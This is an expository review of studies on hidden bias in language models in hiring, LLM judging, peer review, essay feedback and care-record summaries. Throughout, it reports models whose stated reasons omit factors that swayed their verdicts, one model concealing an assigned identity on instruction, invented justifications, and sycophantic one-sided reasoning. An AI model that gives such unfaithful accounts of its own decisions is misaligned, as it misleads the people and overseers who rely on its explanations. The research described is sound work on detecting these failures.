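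A model can also refer to a group indirectly through a *proxy*, a trait or activity associated with the group. It might praise an applicant's work for a society of Black engineers, and the checker might not count this as citing race, even though an attentive reader could see the connection. Such praise is hard to classify because the work may also be a genuine qualification.

Other unmentioned factors may be legitimate reasons for a decision. QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish by 4 points. The job didn't require Spanish, but a bilingual employee may still be useful. To see whether the preference was for languages in general, Arcuschin and colleagues tested four other models with French, German, Mandarin and Spanish. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points in all four. French and German had little effect, and Mandarin had a clear effect in only one model. This suggests that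 the models partly responded to the ethnicity associated with a language, but each result came from only 200 pairs and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Finally, an instruction can remove a factor from a model's stated reasoning without removing its effect on the answer. The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo answer political questions as a "radical Republican", which raised its rate of agreement by 32 points, and it cited this identity in 48% of the relevant answers. When they also told it to hide the identity, it never mentioned it, but agreement rose by 39 points. Although an anti-bias instruction doesn't ask for concealment, a model that learns to treat race as a forbidden topic could also be influenced by race without mentioning it, and an employer reading its reasoning would see no sign of this.

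An applicant's group can also affect a model's estimate without noticeably affecting its stated reasons. In a study by Keita and colleagues, models estimated a salary and wrote a short recommendation for each applicant. Male names and pronouns raised some of the salary estimates but rarely had a significant effect on how many words for warmth or assertiveness the recommendations contained. Someone who read only the recommendations would have seen little sign of the pay gap.

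### Judges that don't mention the label

An LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares pieces of work, should ignore who wrote them. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested this by adding false labels. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and briefly explained their choices. A sentence after each pair stated, for example, that the first text was from 2025 and the second from 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels and ran the comparison again.

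They used two measures. *Verdict shift* is how much more often the judge picks the first text when it has the favourable label than when the second text has it. *Cue acknowledgement* is the share of explanations that cite the label. GPT-4o chose the first answer to factual questions 72% of the time when it was labelled as new and 42% of the time when it was labelled as old, a shift of 30 points. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in this figure, as they do in a decision gap, so more than 30 of the 100 verdicts may have changed.

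Both judges also preferred texts labelled as human to those labelled as the work of a language model. With the stories, this preference shifted Gemini's verdicts by 22 points. GPT-4o's preference was stronger when the label named a human expert. Some of the other shifts were only 3 to 7 points, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 100 pairs. The acknowledgement rate was zero throughout, and the judges attributed their choices to qualities such as clarity and completeness.

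Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, education, gender and ethnicity. These are the verdict shifts for two of the judges when they compared stories, in percentage points:

| Favoured label, if the shift is positive | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| New rather than old text | 16 | 71 |
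| Human rather than language model | 16 | 25 |
| Educated rather than uneducated author | 8 | 65 |
| Older rather than younger author | 8 | 29 |
| Male rather than female author | −2 | −6 |
| Black rather than white author | 0 | 4 |

Neither judge cited any of these labels in more than 1.5% of its explanations. For the first four labels, the explanations left out a real influence, at least in Claude's case. Gender may not have had an influence. Across all six judges and both kinds of text, the gender shifts ranged from about −6 to +4 points with no consistent direction, and no explanation mentioned the author's gender. Researchers therefore need to measure the shift before they can interpret a zero acknowledgement rate.

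The gender result is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that a test with 200 pairs can reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points or more. This test had half as many pairs, so it could easily have missed gaps of the size they found in hiring. A plain statement that the author is female may also affect a model differently from a woman's name on a résumé, because the statement makes the purpose of the test more obvious.

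For one judge, Qwen3-235B, how often its explanations mentioned an attribute was a poor guide to how much that attribute affected its verdicts. When it compared factual answers, 57% of its explanations mentioned the date and 46% mentioned the author's ethnicity, but the date shifted its verdicts by 32 points and ethnicity by only 3. When it compared stories, only 5% of its explanations mentioned the date and 4% mentioned ethnicity, yet the date still shifted its verdicts by 29 points. Someone who looked only at mentions would have overestimated the effect of ethnicity on the factual comparisons and missed the effect of the date on the story comparisons.

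Some of these shifts may not be biases. A 1950 answer to a scientific question may be out of date, and an expert is more likely to be right. The judges had no way to detect that the labels were false. But a judge that relied on the date for a good reason could have included that reason in its explanation, and most never did. The prompt called for only a brief explanation, so the omission is weaker evidence than it would be in several paragraphs of reasoning.

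### When the explanation changes but the verdict doesn't

A label can affect what a judge writes as well as what it decides. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, propose *cue invariance* as a test that covers both. If the texts stay the same and only an irrelevant label changes, the probability of each verdict should stay the same:

P(verdict | texts, label) = P(verdict | texts)

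The measurable features of the explanation should also stay the same on average. They call a shift in the verdict towards the label *outcome anchoring*, and a shift in the explanation towards it *rationale anchoring*. Rationale anchoring can happen without outcome anchoring, so checking only for flipped verdicts would miss it.

They asked five small open-weight models to compare summaries of the same document under five conditions: no labels, correct labels, swapped labels, an official-looking but meaningless badge, and swapped labels followed by the correct ones. The labels stated whether a summary came from a language model or from older software. In most tests, both summaries were actually paraphrases by the same language model, so there was little real difference between them.

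Even without labels, the judges almost always chose one of these paraphrases as the winner and explained why it was better, though the prompt allowed ties. Participants in the casuistry experiments were in a similar position, since they had to choose between two closely matched candidates and could find a respectable reason for either.

When the researchers revealed the correct labels after showing swapped ones, the judges changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time, even though the summaries were the same. This large effect probably overstates how much a label matters by itself, because a correction from the user may also suggest to the model that its first answer was wrong.

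The other results on verdicts are harder to interpret. All of the movement in verdicts went in the direction the label favoured when the labels were correct, but almost none did when they were swapped. A judge that relied on labels should have followed the false ones as well. The measure also counts only the share of the movement that follows the label, so it can reach its maximum of 1 even if very few verdicts change.

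For cases where swapping the labels did not change the verdict, Tapwal and colleagues then measured how much the explanation differed from the one written without labels. They report distances of about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means as different as possible. Distances that large would mean the two explanations were almost entirely different, which is hard to believe when both defend the same choice. In their later tests, the same measure gives 0.08 to 0.28.

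Tapwal and colleagues' second measure is whether an explanation's wording is closer to a description of the favoured label or the other one. Mistral 7B's explanations matched the favoured label about 43% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B's 25% to 35%, and the other three models' at most about 10%. But the meaningless badge produced similar rates in the more susceptible models, and they don't report a rate for explanations written without labels. They also give no confidence intervals, and acknowledge that their scores depend on the software that compares the texts. The experiment provides a useful way to separate changes in a verdict from changes in its explanation, but only weak evidence of how often the explanation changes when the verdict doesn't.

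## Do models dwell on the faults of some groups?

A model can write a harsher assessment of one applicant than of another with the same record without citing either person's group as a reason. Few researchers have measured this directly, and those who did mostly found little difference in how negative the text was, even where the scores differed. One of the clearest differences was that a model left health problems out of its summaries about women, who could receive less care as a result.

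### How to measure emphasis

To test whether a model names more faults for one group, a researcher can split each assessment into statements that make a single point, then code each one as positive, negative or neutral. In the write-ups of Tamika Williams and Todd Baker, for example, twenty years in IT would count as positive and Baker's missing location as negative. The researcher removes names and pronouns before coding to keep the coder's own bias from affecting the result.

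The group that models rate lower may not be the one a reader expects. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026), white men without degrees got lower ratings than others with the same stated finances or occupation.

The next step is to compare the counts within each counterfactual pair. Say that over 1,000 pairs the model names 2.0 faults on average for one group and 2.3 for the other, and that the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of 2. The standard error of the average difference is then:

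standard error = 2 / √1,000 ≈ 0.063

The gap of 0.3 faults is almost five times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.42 faults. With only 100 pairs, the standard error would be 0.2, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

Much of the variation between pairs may have nothing to do with the group, because a model can write different text each time it gets the same prompt. To find out how much, the researcher runs the same version of each file twice. Random variation tends to cancel out of an average, so it is unlikely to produce a gap of 0.3 over 1,000 pairs. It matters more if she wants to know how much a name changes the text in either direction. If two runs of the same file differ with a standard deviation of 1.9, she can subtract that variance from the variance between names:

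2² − 1.9² = 0.39

The square root is about 0.6, so the effect of the name varies between files by about 0.6 faults. Without the reruns, she might have attributed all the variation to the name.

Many studies use an easier method, *sentiment analysis*, in which software scores how positive a text sounds. The scores can be unreliable. Rickman (2025) tried three sentiment tools in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* and dropped one because it scored otherwise identical texts about men and women differently. The other two hardly agreed (their correlation was 0.09), and longer summaries scored as more positive on one but more negative on the other.

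Counting faults has limits too. Longer assessments usually contain more faults, so the researcher should also compare the share of statements that are negative. A count also gives a formatting complaint the same weight as a suspicion of fraud, such as the one Claude raised about the janitor's loan application.

### Nearly a million résumé summaries

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, used a similar design on a very large scale. They built 1,073 synthetic résumés covering 232 job titles and matched them with real job postings. Each résumé appeared under eight names suggesting a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. GPT-4o-mini and three open-weight models summarised every version twice. The first three sentences of each summary had to report facts from the résumé, and the fourth had to explain how the applicant's experience fitted the job.

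On average, the summaries were about equally positive for every group. The largest difference in sentiment was about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the largest difference in length was less than one word. The factual sentences also stayed largely the same. The study included more than 900,000 summaries, enough to detect tiny differences, so this is strong evidence that these models don't describe any of the groups more negatively on average in this kind of summary.

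However, the format left little room to mention faults. Only one sentence in four was an evaluation, and the prompt asked how the applicant fitted the job. A prompt that asked for concerns might produce larger differences between groups.

The wording did depend slightly on the name. Nghiem and colleagues measured the overlap between two summaries as the number of different words they share, divided by the number that appear in either. They then compared two kinds of overlap:

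excess change = overlap between different names − overlap between reruns with the same name

For all four models, changing the name altered the wording more than rerunning the prompt did. The effect was larger in the later sentences and in the open-weight models.

In most summaries, the evaluative sentence hardly changed with the applicant's name, but in a few it changed a lot, and no group consistently came off worse. When a language model then judged the applicants, these differences in framing made its hiring judgments less stable. Nghiem and colleagues call this *symmetric instability*. An audit that compares group averages could miss it, but applicants whose verdicts flip are still treated arbitrarily, even if their group isn't disadvantaged overall.

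It is less clear that race or gender causes the instability. The models used *greedy decoding*, always choosing the most likely next word, so two runs of the same prompt should produce almost the same text. Almost any change to the prompt, even replacing one White man's name with another, could alter the text more than a rerun would. Comparing names from the same group would show how much of the change depends on the group.

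The prompt told the models to leave out sensitive attributes and refer to the applicant as "they". The models nearly always complied. 99.6% of the summaries omitted the first name, and none contained a surname or a gendered pronoun. This instruction differs slightly from an anti-bias instruction because it controls what the summary may mention, not how the model should judge the applicant. A recruiter who read only the summary would rarely know who the applicant was, but the name could still have influenced the wording.

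### Lower scores without more criticism

A peer review is a better place to look for faults, since its purpose is to find them. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini review ten recent papers from a leading science journal under invented authors' names. They varied the name and the university, which was either prestigious (Harvard or Stanford) or less prestigious (Bridgewater State or California State University, Stanislaus). The model reviewed each combination of author, university and paper 50 times as an editor and 50 times as a specialist reviewer.

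These are the average results in the August 2026 version of the study:

| | Prestigious university | Less prestigious university |
|---|---|---|
| Editor's score out of 100 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| Reviewer's score out of 100 | 72.4 | 72.0 |
| Reviewer recommends rejection | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Comments per review | 8.497 | 8.504 |

The model scored papers from less prestigious universities about 1.0% lower as editor and 0.6% lower as reviewer, but made almost the same number of comments on them. They received 0.11% more comments, which is less than one extra comment per hundred reviews. That difference was significant only at the 10% level, so it may well be chance.

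The total number of comments could be the same for both groups even if the kind of comment differed. For example, authors at less prestigious universities could have received 0.3 more critical comments and 0.3 fewer constructive ones. The appendix reports that the average review had 3.80 constructive comments and 4.71 critical ones, but doesn't give separate figures for each group. The published prompt also tells the model to report only the total number of issues, so it is unclear how the model came to separate the two kinds. Howell and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could compare the groups.

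The number of comments also varied little between reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.8. GPT-4o-mini seems to write eight or nine comments on almost any paper. If so, a harsher view of an author would show in how serious the comments are, which a count can't measure.

The study also cannot show whether the comments influenced the score. The model gave the score, the comments and the recommendation in response to separate prompts, and its instructions for scoring were to return only a number. A reviewer who has to list a paper's faults before scoring it might behave differently.

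Gender and race made almost no difference to the number of comments. Reviews averaged 8.498 comments for women, 8.503 for men, and between 8.49 and 8.51 for every racial group. The scores differed slightly more. The editor scored women and Black authors about 0.2% lower, and the reviewer scored Black authors about 0.3% lower.

Being at a less prestigious university hurt women more than men. The extra penalty was a 0.6% lower reviewer's score and a 1.6 percentage point increase in recommended rejections, and both results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The number of comments did not follow this pattern. The prompts contained no anti-bias instruction, so the study can't show whether one would have reduced the penalties.

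All ten papers had already been published in a selective journal. Weaker papers would have more faults for a reviewer to choose from, and more of these papers would be close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect the prestige penalty to persist for such papers and perhaps grow. Differences in the comments might also persist or grow.

### Warmer words, lower salary estimates

A model's text and scores can also favour different groups. In the study by Keita and colleagues, models gave higher salary estimates to men but wrote slightly more positive recommendations for women. The difference in tone was at most 0.009 on a scale from −1 to 1, but it favoured women in nine of the ten combinations of model and role.

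The kind of praise differed more. The researchers sorted the adjectives in each recommendation into categories, including warmth (friendly or moral) and agency (assertive). Depending on the model and role, the share of warmth adjectives was 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points higher for women, and the share of agency adjectives was 0.3 to 2.1 points higher for men. Both kinds of word are compliments, so the models weren't dwelling on women's faults here, but the difference could still hurt a woman who applies for a job where the employer wants an assertive leader.

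Most of the difference came from the models repeating gendered descriptions that the researchers had added to the résumés. To measure the remaining difference, the researchers removed the same added words from both recommendations in each pair. "Strong", for example, had been added only to the men's résumés. Removing it only from the men's recommendations would have made women seem to receive more agency words, even from an unbiased model.

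This reduced the warmth difference in the recruiter role from 1.0–2.3 points to 0–1.3 points, and the agency difference from 0.9–2.1 points to 0–0.5 points. DeepSeek kept 70% of its warmth difference, so copying doesn't fully explain the difference.

Differences by race had no consistent direction. In the senior expert role, 48 of 130 comparisons of warmth and agency words were significant. Of these, 27 matched a stereotype and 21 went against one.

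Both role descriptions mentioned fairness, but neither included a direct instruction to ignore race or gender. The models produced the salary and the recommendation in response to separate requests. The researchers ran some prompts twice to measure random variation, but only for GPT-4o-mini's salary estimates and job suggestions, so there is no baseline for the small differences in wording.

Keita and colleagues note that Wan and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in reference letters written by language models. If models mostly copy the wording they are given, a manager who drafts a performance review from notes that call a woman "supportive" and a man "decisive" will probably get those words back. This can happen even if the model has no bias of its own, but the review will look like an independent opinion.

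### Praise in place of criticism

Feedback on schoolwork shows more clearly how a label can change which faults a model mentions. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) gave four models 600 essays by American eighth-graders (usually aged 13 or 14). The prompt told the model to act as an English teacher and comment on passages of the essay. Some prompts added a sentence about the student, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is White".

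The researchers then looked for words that appeared more often with one label than with its opposite. These are some of the words that changed most:

| Label | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|
| Black, compared with White | great, excellent, powerful, personal | unclear, evidence, spelling, should |
| Hispanic, compared with White | English, formal, family, cultural | evidence, reasoning, claim, error |
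| Female, compared with male | love, wonderful, appreciate, empathy | explain, specific, data, contradict |
| Low-achieving, compared with high-achieving | unclear, error, vague, correct | compelling, excellent, nuanced, potential |

The models praised an essay more and criticised it less when it was labelled as a Black student's, which is evidence against the idea that they dwell on the faults of minority students. They more often asked for evidence and pointed out unclear sentences when the label said the student was White. The results for Hispanic students were mixed, because the models commented less on their arguments but reminded them more often about standard English, as if the students were still learning the language.

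Extra praise can still put a student at a disadvantage. Feedback is meant to help students revise, and a student who hears only that a story is powerful doesn't learn that the argument lacks evidence. Tan and colleagues describe this as withholding feedback.

Labelling a student a low achiever made the models dwell on faults. For identical essays, the models made short corrections if the prompt said the student didn't meet academic standards, and suggested ways to develop the argument if it said the student exceeded them. The 20 words most typical of feedback to low achievers made up 10.6% of the feedback without a label, about 13.0% for supposed low achievers, and about 6.4% for supposed high achievers. These figures are only a rough measure of criticism, because the 20 words included general ones such as "try" and "good".

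Those percentages probably exaggerate the effects. The researchers chose the 20 words because they were more common with one label, then measured how common those words were in the same feedback. Picking words this way would make even random differences look like an effect. It would be better to choose the words from feedback on half the essays and count them in feedback on the other half. Requiring a word to stand out in more than one model reduces the problem, as does the large sample.

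The prompts also asked for feedback suited to "the student's needs", so a model could reasonably take a sentence about the student as a request to adapt. Basic corrections may be what a struggling student needs, but a student's race is a weaker reason to change the feedback. When the researchers used only names, such as Lakisha or Emily, the effects were smaller and less consistent. None of the published prompts contains an anti-bias instruction. The models also didn't grade the essays, so the study can't show whether the feedback matched a score.

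### Style without a count of faults

*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2026) also compared feedback on 600 student essays, using six models. It did include reruns of the same prompts. The method turns each piece of feedback into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the distance between the embeddings for two versions of an essay.

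In one experiment, researchers changed gendered words in the essay itself, so a boy who wanted to be a cowboy became a girl who wanted to be a cowgirl. Switching male words to female ones changed the feedback in all six models, with small to medium effects, but the reverse switch had no clear effect in most of the tests. Feedback often quotes the essay, so some change in the feedback's embeddings would be natural. But quotation alone should have produced a similar effect in both directions, and the cause of the asymmetry is unclear.

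A second experiment changed the stated author instead of the people in the essay. The prompt described the author as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school. The feedback for John and Emily differed in GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, but not detectably in Gemini 2.5 Pro or two DeepSeek models. The reruns showed only negligible differences in all six models, so random variation is unlikely to explain the larger effects.

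An embedding distance can't show which version was more critical, so the researchers read examples to interpret the differences. They found that girls got warmer but more directive feedback, such as "Avoid overly complex sentences", while boys more often got suggestions phrased as options, such as "You could". The measured difference between boys and girls was small. On an index of language that supports a student's independence, GPT-4o mini scored 28.0 for boys, 27.1 for girls and 25.5 for Alex, a student of unstated gender.

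Du and colleagues took their examples and text statistics from feedback that had shown clear differences, so the typical difference may be smaller. They describe no anti-bias instruction and didn't ask the models for grades. Their evidence is about style and doesn't show whether the models named more faults for either gender.

### When leaving out a problem does harm

A model that overlooks someone's weaknesses helps them in hiring but may harm them in social care, where people receive help on the basis of need. Rickman tested this with real records describing the situations of older people who received care in London. A language model made a second version of each record with the gender changed throughout. The final sample contained 617 pairs.

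Four models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, which gave 3,702 summaries per gender for each model. Rickman counted words related to four themes. The table shows the totals for the two newer models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, both from 2024:

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
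| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health for men than for women. The physical health difference amounts to one extra word in every five or six summaries. Its summaries of men's records were also more negative on both sentiment measures. Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in themes or individual words, so the problem isn't common to all models, even among those of similar size and age.

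Gemma summarised the same records differently for men and women. It wrote that one man had received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", but for a woman with the same record it mentioned "subsequent health complications". It described another man as having a complex medical history, and the matching woman as living alone in a town house. It used "unable" more for men (373 times, compared with 276 for women) and "despite" more for women (753 times, compared with 478 for men), often to say that a woman was coping despite her condition.

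A difference like this could mean that the model left out women's problems or invented some for men. Rickman therefore checked whether any of 54 medical terms appeared in a summary but not in the original record. This happened only 18 times across all four models, out of about 1.6 million opportunities, so omission was the main cause.

The statistical tests for the themes treat each word as independent, but words about the same illness tend to appear together, so the results look somewhat more certain than they are. Rickman also didn't run the same version twice to measure random variation. But many of the differences in individual words held up in a second analysis that accounted for which record each summary came from, and the same procedure found no differences in Llama 3.

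A few striking pairs of summaries are poor evidence of bias in a model. Over all the summaries in the study, two of the older models, Google's T5 and Meta's BART, did not consistently dwell on women's faults. T5 showed no significant gender difference in any theme, and BART used more subjective language for men. Yet some individual pairs would suggest otherwise. T5 wrote that a woman was dishevelled and her clothes were dirty, while the matching man was "fine". BART included a sentence about a woman's "unwise decisions" that it left out for the man.

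Rickman did not measure care decisions and does not describe any instruction to avoid bias. If a summary understates the woman's needs, a care manager who meets her in person might correct it, but a manager who uses summaries to decide whom to visit first may not meet her. Whether an omission helps or harms depends on the decision, so researchers should code each statement by its likely effect on that decision. In an application for care, for example, "she manages well despite her dementia" would count against the applicant even though it sounds kind.

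Clinicians' own notes also differ in emphasis. In *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, Markowitz (2022) analysed 1.8 million notes from an American hospital and found that physicians wrote less about pain for Black and Asian patients than for White patients. The notes describe different patients, so some of the contrast may reflect real differences between them.

### The same faults with different weights

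A model that doesn't name more faults may still weight them differently, and a word count would miss this. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) tests for it by estimating how much each characteristic of a freelancer adds to a model's score. A simplified version of the method looks like this:

score = a + b × experience + c × group + d × (experience × group)

Here, "group" is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. An extra year of experience adds *b* points for people outside the group and *b* + *d* points for people in it. The number *c* is a bonus or penalty that doesn't depend on experience. If *b* is 2 and *d* is −0.5, ten years of experience add 20 points for someone outside the group and 15 for someone in it.

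The study found that the language model was stricter about some professional qualifications and more lenient about others depending on a person's gender, ethnic origin and education. These differences affected scores far less than the qualifications themselves, which helped the basic statistical model explain 90% of the variation.

Howell and colleagues found lower scores with almost the same number of comments. Biased weighting could explain this, but so could a flat penalty for an unfamiliar university or harsher wording that their count didn't detect. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need papers with known strengths and weaknesses to estimate how much each strength or weakness affects the score for different authors.

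### Tests of the whole claim

The full claim is that a model told to be fair names or stresses more of one group's faults, and that this lowers that group's scores. None of the studies of text described here tests all of it. Nghiem and colleagues come closest to testing the link between wording and outcome, since they passed the evaluations on to a judge, but they found no group that was consistently disadvantaged and gave no anti-bias instruction as such. Howell and colleagues, and Keita and colleagues, measured both text and scores, but in separate requests. The studies of essay feedback and care records have no scores.

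Karvonen and Marks have already collected reasons along with verdicts in some of their hiring tests, all of which included an anti-bias instruction. Another researcher could count the faults in those responses. If the gap were 0.3 faults with a standard deviation of 2, as in the worked example, about 350 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

A link between the faults a model lists and its verdict would still not prove that the faults caused the verdict, because a model that already leans towards rejection may list more faults to support it. To test this, a researcher could edit the reasons so that both sides of a pair name the same faults, then have the model continue from the edited text to a verdict. If the decision gap shrank, the emphasis on faults was probably contributing to it, but if the gap stayed the same, the emphasis was more likely a by-product of the leaning.

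## Is this the same thing people do?

In part. Like the participants in the casuistry experiments, language models can lean towards a group and then give respectable reasons that leave the group out. It is less clear whether they adjust their standards to suit a favourite, and nobody has a good test of whether a model's reasons are sincere. The table compares the four parts of the human pattern:

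| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Prior leaning | Many experiments find one, though its direction varies | Tested directly in many models |
| Flexible criteria | Found in the original experiments, but not in the large replication | One study found different weights for different groups |
| Acceptable reasons | Participants rarely cited race or gender | Tested directly, with similar results |
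| Apparent sincerity | Some participants reported feeling objective | Analogy only |

### A leaning and a respectable reason

People and models are often biased in different directions. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) covers hiring decisions by 29 models, which favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. Field experiments on human employers have found the opposite racial gap. The study also found that alignment training shifted the models' internal representation of disability towards lower hiring odds and those of race and gender towards higher odds. The theory of aversive racism attributes the human gap to negative feelings about Black people, which can't explain a bias in their favour. The biases therefore probably have different causes, even where people and models give similar reasons afterwards.

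*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) comes close to the casuistry experiments because models had to compare two equally qualified candidates, though they could decline to choose. When the résumés indicated race or gender, most of the models picked a winner in more than 10% of cases. Their short justifications sometimes admitted that the candidates were equal and then cited something untrue, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. The researchers found these false reasons by reading outputs, so it is uncertain how common they are. Participants in the human experiments usually cited a qualification that their favourite really had, which is much harder to catch.

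### Do models bend their criteria?

The best evidence on criteria comes from *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, which tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a French freelance market. Gemini scored each of 10,800 invented developer profiles out of 10 for each of 16 project descriptions. The prompt contained no fairness instruction. On average, a woman's name or an Arabic man's name changed the score by at most 0.002 points compared with a European man's name.

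Those averages leave out small differences in how much each trait affected the score. Too little experience lowered a developer's score by about 2.25 points, but by 0.07 points less if the developer had an Arabic name. Having no reputation on the platform lowered the score by about 1.2 points, and by 0.07 points more if the developer had an Arabic name. Gemini was also stricter with women who charged too little and more lenient with women who charged too much.

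Gemini's behaviour differed somewhat from what people did in the casuistry experiments. An evaluator who bends the criteria for a favourite would be expected to excuse whatever that person lacks, but Gemini excused some of the Arabic candidates' weaknesses and penalised others. It seems to have applied slightly different rules to each group, with effects that largely cancelled out. The test also scored freelancers one at a time, and demographic traits mattered more in a preliminary test that ranked freelancers against each other.

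No published study appears to have repeated either of the main human designs on a language model. To repeat the casuistry experiment, a researcher would swap which candidate had more education and which had more experience, then ask the model to choose one and rate the importance of education out of 10. These are invented results for three possible models:

| Model | Chooses the woman when she has more education | Chooses the woman when she has more experience | Importance of education when the woman has more | Importance of education when the man has more |
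|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values education | 80% | 20% | 8 | 8 |
| Favours women, with fixed criteria | 70% | 70% | 6 | 6 |
| Favours women and bends its criteria | 70% | 70% | 8 | 5 |

Only the model in the last row does what the human participants did. It makes the same choices as the model above it, so the researcher needs the importance ratings to tell the two models apart.

The commitment test in *Constructed Criteria* would also be easy to adapt. The model would write weighted hiring criteria either before or after seeing the applicant's name, then decide. If the decision gap shrank only when the criteria came first, flexible criteria were probably contributing to the gap. In another condition, the researcher could supply criteria that the model had written for the same job in a separate session. If the gap shrank just as much, that would suggest that fixed criteria are enough, even when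 the model has made no commitment in the current conversation.

### Which comes first, the decision or the reasons?

If a model decides first and justifies the decision afterwards, its internal activity should show some sign of the decision before the model writes anything. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for such a sign in three small open-weight models. The models answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science and algebra, with and without a hint that a particular option was correct. The hint was an expert's suggestion, an answer the researchers had written into the conversation as the model's own, or a tag in the prompt marking the "correct" choice.

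Mirtaheri and Belkin called a response *motivated* if the model switched to the hinted option. They kept only responses whose reasoning didn't mention the hint, so in the motivated cases the model defended the new answer as if it had reached it independently. The model rarely switched to any other option, which suggests that few of the motivated cases were chance changes.

They then trained a *probe*, a separate program that makes predictions from a model's internal activations. The probe used activations from just before the model began reasoning to predict whether the response would be motivated. Its AUC was between 65% and 82%. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen motivated case higher than a randomly chosen case of another kind, so 50% is no better than guessing.

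A harder task is to tell whether a model that gave the hinted answer would have given it without the hint. On this task, the early probe did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the finished reasoning. A probe trained on activations from the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

Something that influences the answer is therefore present before the reasoning starts, though it need not be a decision. A model that is unsure of an answer is probably easier to sway, so the probe may partly have detected uncertainty. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features the probe relied on help cause the behaviour. The task was also very different from judging people, because a hint points to one option, which a name on a résumé doesn't do.

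*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that an early signal can cause the decision. The researchers studied whether models chose to use a software tool, and could often predict the choice before the reasoning began. They then *steered* the model, altering its activations directly to push it towards the opposite choice. This reversed its behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test, and the reasoning often justified the new choice. The researchers know that steering changed the decision, but the model's reasons don't mention it. Because steering is an artificial intervention, the result doesn't show how often models rationalise without it.

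Other experiments suggest that models form some decisions while reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested a model that had to decide whether to intervene. When it answered without reasoning, a probe could read the decision almost perfectly from its activations at the end of the prompt (an AUC of 0.997). When it reasoned first, the decision was hard to read until near the end of the reasoning. If hiring decisions work the same way, a model that gives only a verdict may have decided before it writes anything, while one that reasons first may still be influenced by what it writes.

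### Five kinds of one-sided reasoning

The reasoning itself can strengthen or weaken a leaning. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user or flatter them. They gave six models about 3,100 questions with correct answers and about 3,100 on matters of opinion, such as moral dilemmas. Some prompts included a suggestion from the user or from a Stanford professor.

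Asking for reasoning usually made the models less sycophantic. When the professor suggested a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5 changed 84% of its correct answers without reasoning and 21% with it. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose rate rose from 16% to 25%. Most models also followed the suggestion more often on questions they had originally got wrong, which fits the idea that Mirtaheri and Belkin's probe partly detected uncertainty.

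Feng and colleagues then stopped the reasoning of three open-weight models at ten points and measured which answer each model favoured. The models often favoured the suggestion from the start. In some responses that preference grew, in others it faded, and some models began with their own answer and moved towards the suggestion. The idea that a model decides first and then invents an excuse doesn't fit all of these cases. It doesn't fit people well either, since participants in *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias* also produced justifications while they were still evaluating the candidates.

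When models did follow the suggestion on a question of opinion, the researchers sorted their reasoning into five main categories. The hiring examples in this table are invented:

| Category | What the model does | What it might look like in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| One-sidedness | Gives only the benefits of its choice or the drawbacks of the alternative | Lists an applicant's gaps and none of her strengths |
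| Trivialising costs | Mentions a drawback but dismisses it without a good reason | Says that a lack of management experience is "easily fixed" |
| Forced justification | Invents weak excuses or exaggerated fears | Speculates that a former soldier will never adapt to an office |
| Inconsistency | Argues for one conclusion, or neither, then chooses the other | Praises an applicant throughout, then rejects him |
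| False compromise | Invents a middle way that isn't one of the options | Rejects an applicant but recommends her for a job that doesn't exist |

One-sidedness was the most common pattern. In one dilemma, a novelist feels guilty about enjoying the torture scenes he writes, and the user suggests he should stop. Qwen discussed his mental health and the possible harm to readers, said very little about what the book would lose, and agreed with the user. In another, a couple worry that surrogacy would exploit the surrogate. Qwen raised the concern, then treated it as manageable with safeguards and counselling, and recommended surrogacy, as the user had suggested.

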